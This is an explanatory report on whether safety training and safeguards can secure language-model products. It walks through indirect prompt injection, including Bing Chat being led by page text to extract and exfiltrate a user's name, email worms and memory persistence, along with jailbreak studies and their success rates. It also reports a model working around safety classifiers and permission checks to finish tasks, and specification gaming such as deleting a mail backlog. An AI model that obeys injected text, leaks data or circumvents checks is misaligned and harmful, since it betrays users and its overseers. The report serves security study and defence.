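# Whether current alignment is enough to make language models safe in security-sensitive products

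## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build these models into products, such as an assistant that reads a company's email and can send replies. Suppose a stranger emails the company a message containing text meant for the assistant. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model reads the stranger's text with the rest and, if the attack works, forwards a month of internal messages to an address the stranger chose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes nearly this case. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards.) The stranger needs no password and doesn't have to pick a victim, since one message can go to a thousand inboxes. Because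 the assistant can send replies, the stranger might also have it answer customers in the company's name.

Developers train models to resist this sort of thing, but the claim at issue is that the training isn't good enough for products like the email assistant. Kai Greshake argued in *The Dark Side of LLMs* in March 2023 that nobody could safely deploy the models of the day. Later that year, the philosopher Raphaël Millière judged the existing ways of aligning models insufficient in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023). The worry has since spread beyond researchers. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption, as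 Riggs, Hamin and colleagues report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026).

"Alignment" is an ambiguous term here. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses it for making a model's responses accurate, coherent, safe, ethical and desirable to developers and users, which covers much more than security. The email assistant depends on something narrower, which this report calls safety training. This training comes after the initial text-prediction stage and teaches a model to follow its developer's rules, refuse harmful requests and ignore hostile instructions.

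Some people would not use the word "alignment" here. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that tricks for getting bomb instructions out of a model show misuse by clever users, not misalignment in the model. One reader replied that this argument, taken far enough, would define almost any bad behaviour out of existence. The post has a point about vocabulary, but a company whose mail has leaked has the same problem whichever word is used.

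### How safety training works

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training software repeatedly adjusts it toward the right answer. This process doesn't favour decent answers over vile ones. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-3 could already write homework essays but was unfit for the general public, because a short opening phrase about Muslims was enough to make it produce offensive stereotypes.

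So developers add further rounds of training. In the simplest, people write good replies to many requests, including refusals of the dangerous ones, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. A separate scoring model learns from many such choices to predict what people would pick, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also have an AI rate answers using written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains Claude toward the values in a written constitution, and also pays crowd workers to choose between answers and to attack the model.

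To resist hijacking, developers train models to give real instructions priority over text in a web page or email that only looks like an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is difficult. A model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as a single sequence of text, from which it predicts the next token, and no boundary inside the model separates the two. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by making the database treat that text as data, whatever it contains. David C thinks there is a good chance that language models will never have an equivalent fix.

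All safety training works by changing how likely a model is to give different answers. It makes dangerous answers rare, sometimes very rare, but researchers keep finding prompts that produce them.

### How these products fail

A product is security-sensitive if a misled or misused model in it can leak private data, move money, change code, run commands or give out dangerous capabilities. Such a product can fail in three ways.

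In prompt injection, an outsider hijacks a model by placing instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV and gets a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and has no particular reason to look for hidden text.

The attacker can also be the user. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its developer forbids, and a universal jailbreak works reliably across many harmful requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's designer, from a prompt injection, in which a third party works against the user. Users can sometimes get forbidden help just by asking for it. Anthropic set up Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent without its added safeguards and gave it 61 requests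 that broke the company's rules, such as help with malware, ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of the time, so roughly one plain request in ten went through.

The remaining kind of failure involves no attacker. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten security, for instance through specification gaming, in which a model meets the letter of its task in a way nobody wanted. For example, an email assistant told to clear a backlog might delete the messages in it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a user's task.

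### Safeguards outside the model

Safeguards are protections that don't depend on the model's own training. Some are classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Others are ordinary software, such as permissions that limit which files and tools an agent can use, or a step that asks a person to confirm before the agent sends an email. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for adding several safeguards on top of training, and describes developers adopting this approach so that a single failure does less damage.

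Anthropic's products illustrate the difference between training and safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announces two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification program. If Anthropic trusted training alone to stop misuse in those two fields, it could presumably sell one product to everybody.

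Which safeguard helps depends on the failure. If the email assistant can't send mail, a hijacker can't make it forward the user's mail, and the model can't forward it by mistake. But that restriction doesn't stop a user from getting instructions for a weapon, because the answer itself is harmful and only training or a classifier can block it. For hijacking, David C would put most of the effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning plain code that limits the system's actions the same way every time. He is wary of filters that look for known malicious phrases, because an attacker can reword a message endlessly.

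### Counting successful attacks

An attack success rate is the share of tries in which the attacker gets what they wanted. The catch is what counts as a try. Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker, built by the security firm Gray Swan, went after coding agents in 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each:

| Fable 5.1 as a coding agent | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
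|---|---|---|
| Without injection probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| With injection probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |

The probes are a safeguard that inspects material from the agent's tools before the model acts on it. Someone selling the product would quote the 2% success rate per attempt, but if attackers can keep trying, people whose code is at stake should probably care more about the 18 scenarios that were broken. The successes were also concentrated in some scenarios, while others held throughout. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would break about 98% of scenarios, but they broke 45%.

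Even the row without probes doesn't isolate the training. Anthropic had left its misuse classifiers on, and when one of them fired, the system passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to 95% of the requests that got a valid response. The attacks succeeded on 9.77% of what the older model handled and on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So a safeguard against one danger, hacking by users, had handed most of the work to a model that may well be weaker against another. (The 369 aren't a fair sample, though, since the classifier picked which requests Fable 5.1 kept.)

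An adaptive attacker knows the defence, tries repeatedly and adjusts to the results. The attacker can be a person or a program. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as the attacker. This model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt, with no more access to its target than an ordinary user has. Defences that do well against a fixed list of old attacks often fail against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

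Gray Swan's attacker was only partly adaptive in this sense. It had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran unchanged against the new ones. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, success against Fable 5.1 rose to 56.87% of attempts without probes and 12.80% with them. Anthropic regards that test as highly permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with every failed attempt. That is a fair point about how hard attackers will try, but it gets weaker as they have more to gain.

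### Three readings of the claim

People who say that current alignment isn't enough for these products could mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before.

They may mean that training alone is not enough. Tests with the external safeguards switched off would support this reading if attackers succeeded more often than the product's owner could accept. A model that resisted adaptive attackers without those safeguards, over many scenarios and attempts, would refute it and the two stronger readings. Even some people who think the concern about jailbreaks is overdone support this reading. Narayanan and colleagues, who hold that view, regard RLHF as a great success at preventing accidents and never expected it to stop skilled adversaries. But they call it "extremely dubious" to treat alignment as the primary line of defence for an assistant with access to personal data.

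Or they may mean that training plus safeguards is not enough. The evidence then has to come from whole products, either leaks from assistants that companies have shipped or tests with every protection on. A single leak shows that one product failed once, perhaps because of a bug the vendor soon fixed, so supporting the claim takes a pattern of leaks. If a long adaptive attack on the complete product gained the attacker nothing of value, that would count against the claim. Such a result needs many attempts behind it, because no successes in 1,000 independent attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3 in 1,000.

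The strongest reading is that no design using a current model is safe enough. Examples of broken products can't prove this, however many there are, because another design might be secure. One useful system that can't do serious harm even when an attacker completely controls its model would disprove it. An email assistant that can neither read outside mail nor send any wouldn't count, because it is quite safe but not useful. The best support for this reading is the structural argument that a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. David C, who makes that argument, limits that conclusion to some products. He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

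### What the product can lose

Whether a defence is sufficient therefore depends on the product. In April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison illustrated this with a translation app that he had got to talk like a pirate. This did little harm because the app showed its output only to the person who had typed the input. Serious harm becomes possible when developers give the same model tools. Narayanan and colleagues describe this as the difference between content moderation and software security. A single offensive chatbot reply usually does little harm, and the company can check its logs and block the offender afterwards. But if an assistant hands over a user's mailbox, that one failure can be catastrophic and nobody can undo it.

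David C suggests estimating the possible loss by assuming the attacker has direct access to whatever tools the model can use, and asking what the worst outcome would be. For the email assistant, the attacker would have access to everything in the mailbox and could do whatever a message in the company's name can achieve.

If attacks on a model succeed in 0.1% of attempts (an invented figure), a chatbot gives about one bad answer per thousand attempts, which most companies would accept. But a stranger who emails a thousand companies that use the model as an email assistant can expect about one attack to succeed, and has a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The failures do the stranger almost no harm. If the assistant can only draft replies and an employee sends them, the model and the attack success rate are unchanged, but a successful attack mostly produces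 an odd draft, provided the employee reads it before sending it.

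## Bing Chat in 2023 and the first statement of the claim

In February 2023 Microsoft added Bing Chat, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, to its search engine. It answered questions by searching the web and reading what it found. Preview versions of Microsoft's Edge browser also offered it in a sidebar, where it could read the open page if the user agreed. This helped users summarise long articles, but it also meant that anyone who wrote the page or commented on it could add text that the model would read.

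### What text on a web page could do

*More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 23 February 2023) described how an attacker could use this kind of access. The attacker leaves text where the model will read it, which the researchers called indirect prompt injection. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed an attacker who types to the model directly. Most of the paper's attacks were on mock-up assistants built on an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. The researchers also used planted text to influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and ChatGPT, which they gave an article with an instruction in the middle. They wrote that they lacked access to a wide range of real products, so they couldn't tell whether those were vulnerable. They also wrote that nobody yet knew whether RLHF would help.

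Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) then got access to Bing Chat. Willison (2023) linked to their demonstration on 1 March in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, so it was online within a week. They added the results to a revised version of *Not what you've signed up for*. They put the injected text in pages stored on their own computers to avoid harming anyone.

In one session, a researcher played a journalist who had such a page open and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked what plans the user had, what work they did and whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposed secret community. The link contained the name in scrambled form, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker. The planted text gave the model a goal but didn't specify how to persuade the user. Greshake explains on the demonstration's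 website that the user didn't have to ask about the page. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* describes another example, in which the chatbot said it was placing an order and needed a credit card number.

The more alarming results came from mock-ups. One mock-up assistant could save notes, and the planted text made it save part of the attack. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, which reactivated the attack. In a mock-up email program, a single message made the model forward the attack to everyone in the address book, and other assistants that read it might do the same. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that others later extracted data from.

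Greshake and colleagues did not measure an attack success rate. They thought that doing so in live conversations would be too complex and left it for later work, though they report that their prompts often worked on the first try. Some attacks were fragile. For instance, the text planted for GitHub Copilot had much less effect inside a larger program. The paper is good evidence that such attacks were possible and took little effort, but we can learn little from it about how often a real attacker would have succeeded.

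Microsoft told Vice that the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge" and that it would improve the product's security before general release. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on the GitHub domain that hosted the demonstration, although Greshake writes that he doesn't know why. The same text on another site would presumably still have worked. Bing could also be manipulated without the sidebar. Willison (2023) reports in *Prompt injection* that Bing called the academic Mark Riedl a time travel expert after he hid a line on his profile page asking it to.

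This answered the question the February paper had left open, at least for one product. OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4 partly to make jailbreaks harder, and the model still followed the planted text. The case is weaker evidence about safeguards, because Bing Chat's filter ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak but apparently didn't check text from web pages. Checking that text too might not have helped much, because Greshake also got a disguised message past the filter through the ordinary chat box.

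### Why the model follows the page

A product like the sidebar assistant combines the developer's instructions, content from the open page, the conversation so far and the user's question into one sequence of text. The model processes words from the page in the same way as words from Microsoft. Because training has made it likely to follow instructions, it can also follow a sentence on the page that reads like one. Greshake and colleagues suggested that a model trained to follow instructions better might also follow an attacker's instructions better.

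In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares the problem to the American telephone network of the 1960s. A caller who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network's control signals travelled down the same channel as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but none of this fixed the general problem.

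Database programmers fixed a similar problem, called SQL injection. Suppose an online shop looks up customers by name. If its program pastes whatever the customer typed into a database command, a customer who types database code can change what the command does. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database settles what the command does before it fills in the name, so nothing in the name can change the command. In June 2025 Willison used this example to answer people who told him that no security fix is ever complete. He wrote that parameterised queries protect him fully, and that if he forgets to use one somewhere, he can correct the mistake and be fully protected again.

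The fix works because SQL has a formal grammar, so the database can tell where a command ends and a value begins. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a software developer who observed that prompt injection isn't a syntax error, since a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. The assistant's work also makes it awkward to separate instructions strictly from data. If Anna emails to ask for a meeting on Thursday, the assistant has to understand her request to report it. If the user then says "do what Anna asks", her email rightly becomes an instruction.

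David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect an equally complete fix. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. He adds "inherently" because programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy.

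### Filters and Rice's theorem

Greshake concluded in an essay of 21 March 2023 that "we cannot deploy the current crop of LLMs safely". He spends much of the essay explaining why each of the obvious defences will fail.

Greshake starts with filters and appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1950s result about the limits of computation. The theorem concerns questions about what a program will do when it runs. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Greshake argues that a language model can in principle carry out any computation, so the text it reads is in effect a program. Whether a text will hijack the model is then a question about what a program does, and no filter can always answer it without performing the computation that might do the damage. His example is an encrypted passage, which looks like gibberish to a filter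 but which a capable model might decrypt.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out what results of this kind imply for filters on a model's output, assuming the model could produce any string. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden string and passes every other string.

- If an algorithm can decide whether any given string is in B, that algorithm is a perfect guard.
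- If no algorithm can decide this, no perfect guard exists, because one could use the guard to decide it.
- In that case every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list them, correct them and have a perfect guard after all.

The same reasoning carries over to filters on input, since an attacker can write any string too.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it only excludes a filter that never misses an attack and never raises a false alarm. A filter that blocks everything, for example, catches every injection. Infinitely many mistakes may also be a tiny share of the text that a product handles. Amer and colleagues state that their proof sets no minimum on the average error and doesn't show that guardrails are ineffective. A real product also limits how much its model can read and write, so a perfect filter exists in theory,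 as a table with the right answer for every possible input. But for inputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need a number of entries equal to 1 followed by 5,000 zeros.

Nobody can build that table, and something like Greshake's point applies again once computation is limited. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) contains a proof about filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The proof uses puzzles that take a fixed amount of computation to open and that, by assumption, nobody can open faster. A harmful request locked inside such a puzzle looks like an ordinary prompt to the fast filter, but the slower model has time to open it. The proof covers a specially constructed model that almost always behaves like the original on ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show that any particular product has this weakness. It is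 still a reason to doubt that a fast filter can guarantee the safety of a much slower model.

Greshake concedes that the theorem doesn't settle the practical question. He notes that researchers have built good tools for finding software bugs despite such limits, because they only care about programs that people actually write. He argues that prompt injection is different: "An adversary can and will select unfavorable examples."

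In other words, the attacker looks for the filter's mistakes, so a low average error is not very reassuring. The argument depends more on that answer than on the theorem. The answer is an empirical claim, and its strength depends on how hard the mistakes are to find. Suppose a filter misses one injection in 20. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and an adaptive attacker should do better by learning from the failures. But failures can also expose the attacker, and a filter that raises the number of attempts needed from five to 500 may be very useful. Gray Swan's attacker, for example, succeeded far less often per attempt once Fable 5.1 had injection probes, but still broke nearly half of the scenarios.

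### A second model as supervisor

Another common proposal is to have a second model read the input first and judge whether it is malicious. Greshake replies that a weak supervisor will miss the injection, while one strong enough to understand it might obey it and pass on a malicious message of its own. In the revised paper, Greshake and colleagues add that a simpler model not trained to follow instructions might be safer from hijacking but might also miss a disguised attack.

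The second half of the dilemma overlooks that a model can understand an instruction without following it, and that a developer can restrict the supervisor to answering yes or no. If an attacker hijacks a supervisor restricted in this way, it will give a wrong verdict but cannot pass on a message. The attacker also needs one text that gets past both models. *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022) includes an example that Marco Bueno wrote for this purpose. A supervisor therefore makes an attack harder, but it is uncertain by how much, and probably not by much if both models have the same weaknesses.

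Injection filters also cause false alarms. Willison points out that a translation tool with such a filter couldn't translate his article about prompt injection. He thinks a defence that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will find the remaining 1%, but he allows that 95% may be enough for some applications. These views are compatible if a successful attack on those applications would do little harm.

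Greshake was more hopeful about methods that monitor the model's internal activity for anything unusual as it processes text, although nobody knew whether these would work against an attacker trying to evade them.

### Labels for who is speaking

At the start of March 2023 OpenAI published ChatML, a format that marks which parts of a prompt come from the developer, the user and the model. According to OpenAI's documentation, this gave developers "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections". Greshake took the wording as an admission that the format hadn't solved them yet. He doubted that models would fully resist injections even if they were trained with these markers from the beginning.

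The markers that label who is speaking are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Ordinary software can stop an outsider from forging a marker, but the model treats markers as authoritative only because it was trained to. By contrast, the protection a parameterised query gives a database doesn't depend on training. Willison found a way past GPT-4's separate field for developer instructions in April 2023, and in an August 2024 update he wrote that such fields had still not proved fully reliable. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label.

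Greshake is right that role markers are a learned convention, but we can't infer from this how reliable the convention can become with better training. If a model followed it 99.99% of the time, it would still not be a boundary in the database sense, but it would be useful.

### How far Greshake's claim goes

The phrase "current crop" limits Greshake's claim to the models of early 2023. He writes that he doesn't consider language models dead as a technology, and he calls it unclear whether anyone can make useful models that resist injection. A later model that resisted injection much better would not prove him wrong about the earlier ones.

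Taken literally, his line about deployment means that no design using a current model is safe enough, which is the strongest of the three readings. But his arguments support the middle one, that training plus safeguards is not enough. Training, filters, supervisors and role markers are all meant to keep an attacker from fooling the model. He doesn't examine designs that assume the attacker has succeeded and limit what the model can then do, such as CaMeL, which appeared two years later. Because he doesn't rule those out, he hasn't shown that safe deployment was impossible, even in 2023. Six months earlier, Willison had made a narrower claim, that there may be some systems nobody should build until a robust solution exists. That claim is easier to defend because it allows for products in which a hijacked model can do little harm.

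Greshake also notes that humans can be manipulated, and mentions religious sects. This slightly weakens his argument, since companies routinely let employees who can be fooled handle money. But companies limit what one employee can do alone. A trick that fools one clerk also won't necessarily fool thousands of others at once, though it might if thousands of companies used the same model in place of clerks.

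## Experiments on breaking trained refusals

Greshake argued from a few demonstrations and gave no attack success rates. Three papers from the summer of 2023 reported some, mostly for jailbreaks, which are easier to count than hijackings. To test a jailbreak, a researcher takes a request the model normally refuses, disguises it or adds something to it, and checks whether the model complies. Most of the models did badly, and the way developers train refusals gives some reason to expect that.

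### Average prompts and worst prompts

RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this method, under the name KL-regularised reinforcement learning, among the main approaches to alignment. In its usual form, the training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

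- $x$ is a prompt, and $D$ is the collection of prompts used in training.
- $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives it.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the score from the model that learned to predict people's choices.
- $\pi_0$ is the starting model, before this round of training.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models answer alike and grows as they drift apart.
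- $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the price of drifting.

The penalty is there because a model that chases the reward alone can end up writing strange text that happens to score well.

For security, the important part is $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$, the average over training prompts. A disastrous answer to one prompt in a million hardly changes this average. But an attacker looks for the prompt $x$ with the highest probability of a harmful answer rather than drawing prompts at random from $D$, and that probability can be close to 1 while the average is almost perfect. The attacker also has many prompts to try, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

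Developers know this, so they pay people to attack the model and add those attacks to $D$. The known attacks then fail more often. For all other prompts, developers have to hope that the model generalises from the ones it was trained on.

The penalty also stops training from completely removing any answer the starting model could give. For a prompt that the training has fully covered, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, and the exponential is never zero. For example, if the starting model complies with some dangerous request 10% of the time and a refusal scores $10\lambda$ higher, compliance falls to about 5 in a million. That rate would be fine for most purposes, but it applies only to that prompt, and an attacker can use another.

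Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness by the largest change in a model's output that any permitted change to the input can cause. Computing this worst case exactly is infeasible in most practical settings. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a stronger attack that would succeed.

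### The experiments of summer 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two existing programs that search for text that makes a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The programs could alter up to 30 tokens. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training, the better program succeeded at most 8% of the time. This low rate could mean either that the training worked or that the programs were weak.

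To find out, the researchers built tests with known solutions. They searched by brute force for short texts that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce a very unlikely word, then checked whether the attack programs could find any text that did the same. The better program solved 11% of the tests, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure against Vicuna was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. Image attacks on open models that accept both images and text succeeded every time, because a program can adjust pixels in tiny steps toward a working attack but has to change text by swapping whole tokens. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would work too.

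Two papers from July 2023 supported this. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) wrote most of their attacks by hand, guided by two explanations of why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would conflict with the first two goals. Wei and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which penalises drift from the starting model and so trades safety against staying close to that model. The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered.

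"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 methods of breaking refusals on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing. Asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. The most effective method on each model raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and every request succeeded on both models with at least one method. The researchers then tried the three best methods on 317 new requests that both models had refused. At least one method worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted any that were on topic, without checking their accuracy, so these rates probably overstate how much useful help an attacker got.

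The experiments also support the explanations to some extent. One prompt designed to make refusing awkward worked on 25% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, while a control version with its instructions reversed worked on none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, mostly could not decode requests in a certain encoding, but GPT-4 could and complied with about a third of them. So a more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports evidence for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist separately. But Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

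Claude v1.3 is a good example of the gap between average and worst case. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and a popular role-play prompt that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 worked on none with Claude. Other methods still worked on all 32 requests.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search. Their program worked on open models, whose internals it could inspect, and looked for a string of 20 tokens that would make the model comply when added to any harmful request. A string found using 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new ones with Vicuna, and on 84% with a version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers then tried strings found on open models against commercial ones, with 388 requests:

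| Model | Plain request | At least one string worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues note that the newer models resisted better and that this is some evidence against the prediction that attacks will always win. They also give reasons for caution. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so strings found on Vicuna would be expected to work better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. An input filter also seems to have protected Claude in its chat interface. When one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of them succeeded.

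Some companies soon updated their models to resist these strings. Schwinn and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell whether this fixed the underlying weakness or only hid it.

### Can training ever remove the weakness?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will always make a model misbehave. They treat the model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture:

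$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the weight of the bad one before anyone has typed anything. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem has three assumptions:

- $\alpha$ is greater than zero, however small.
- The bad component's expected score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
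- The components stay distinguishable. When the bad component writes text, each new sentence is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, and the logarithm of the ratio averages more than a constant $\beta$.

Then for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt that pushes the model's expected score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

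The proof works much like updating a belief on evidence. Each sentence typical of the bad component increases the odds that this component is generating the text by a factor of roughly $e^\beta$. After enough such sentences, the bad component dominates, so the next sentence is probably bad as well.

This is worrying because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues estimated from Meta's Llama models that $\log(1/\alpha)$ might lie between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\log(1/\alpha)=20$, $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about five sentences. If better training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one or two more. Generating a thousand answers and showing the one with the best behaviour score would also add about one or two sentences.

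Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it leaves a model vulnerable to adversarial prompts. RLHF seems to fall in this category, because its drift penalty leaves every answer possible. But the theorem also requires the model to have a component that stays bad after any prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. Nobody has shown that real models divide up in this way, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

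The theorem also doesn't give an attacker a way to find the prompt, because the proof draws it from $P_-$, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and using its text as prompts. The original model began to misbehave after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. However, they tested behaviours such as disagreeableness, and a model might be much harder to prompt into giving weapon instructions. The theorem covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block the bad answer.

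Millière reaches a similar conclusion by considering in-context learning, an ability that makes language models useful. If a prompt contains a few English sentences with French translations and then another English sentence, the model will translate the last one, although nobody trained it specifically for that task and its weights don't change. Millière argues that jailbreaks exploit the same ability, since the prompt in effect teaches the model to behave differently, and that developers therefore can't remove the weakness without badly damaging what people want from the model. The argument is closely related to the theorem, whose proof builds on a theory of in-context learning.

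I think the main question is whether a model's ability to learn from its context has to be all or nothing. A developer only needs a model that can't learn from its context to do a small number of dangerous things, not one that ignores its context entirely. Millière gives a good reason to expect this to be hard, but we can't infer from his argument how often attacks will succeed, and success rates have changed a lot since 2023.

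### Claude models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tests models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. Franco first posted the study in June 2026 and later revised it to add Fable 5.1. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks without a human expert. Five models from different companies then judged the answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of them judged the answer harmful.

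Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play prompts, have almost stopped working. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Wei and colleagues relied on similar tricks in 2023. This progress counts against a strict version of Millière's trade-off, since these models are also far more capable than GPT-4 was.

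Two other methods, search and persuasion, did better. Search is an adaptive attack that tries several prompts for each request. In persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, for instance as a professional's question, and gets no feedback. An attempt is one request attacked with one method, however many prompts that takes.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
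|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 5.02% | 8.52% | 8.75% |
| Search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 9.74% | 10.13% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 0.42% | 3.00% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 0.69% | 3.07% | 9.50% |
| Both methods together | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |

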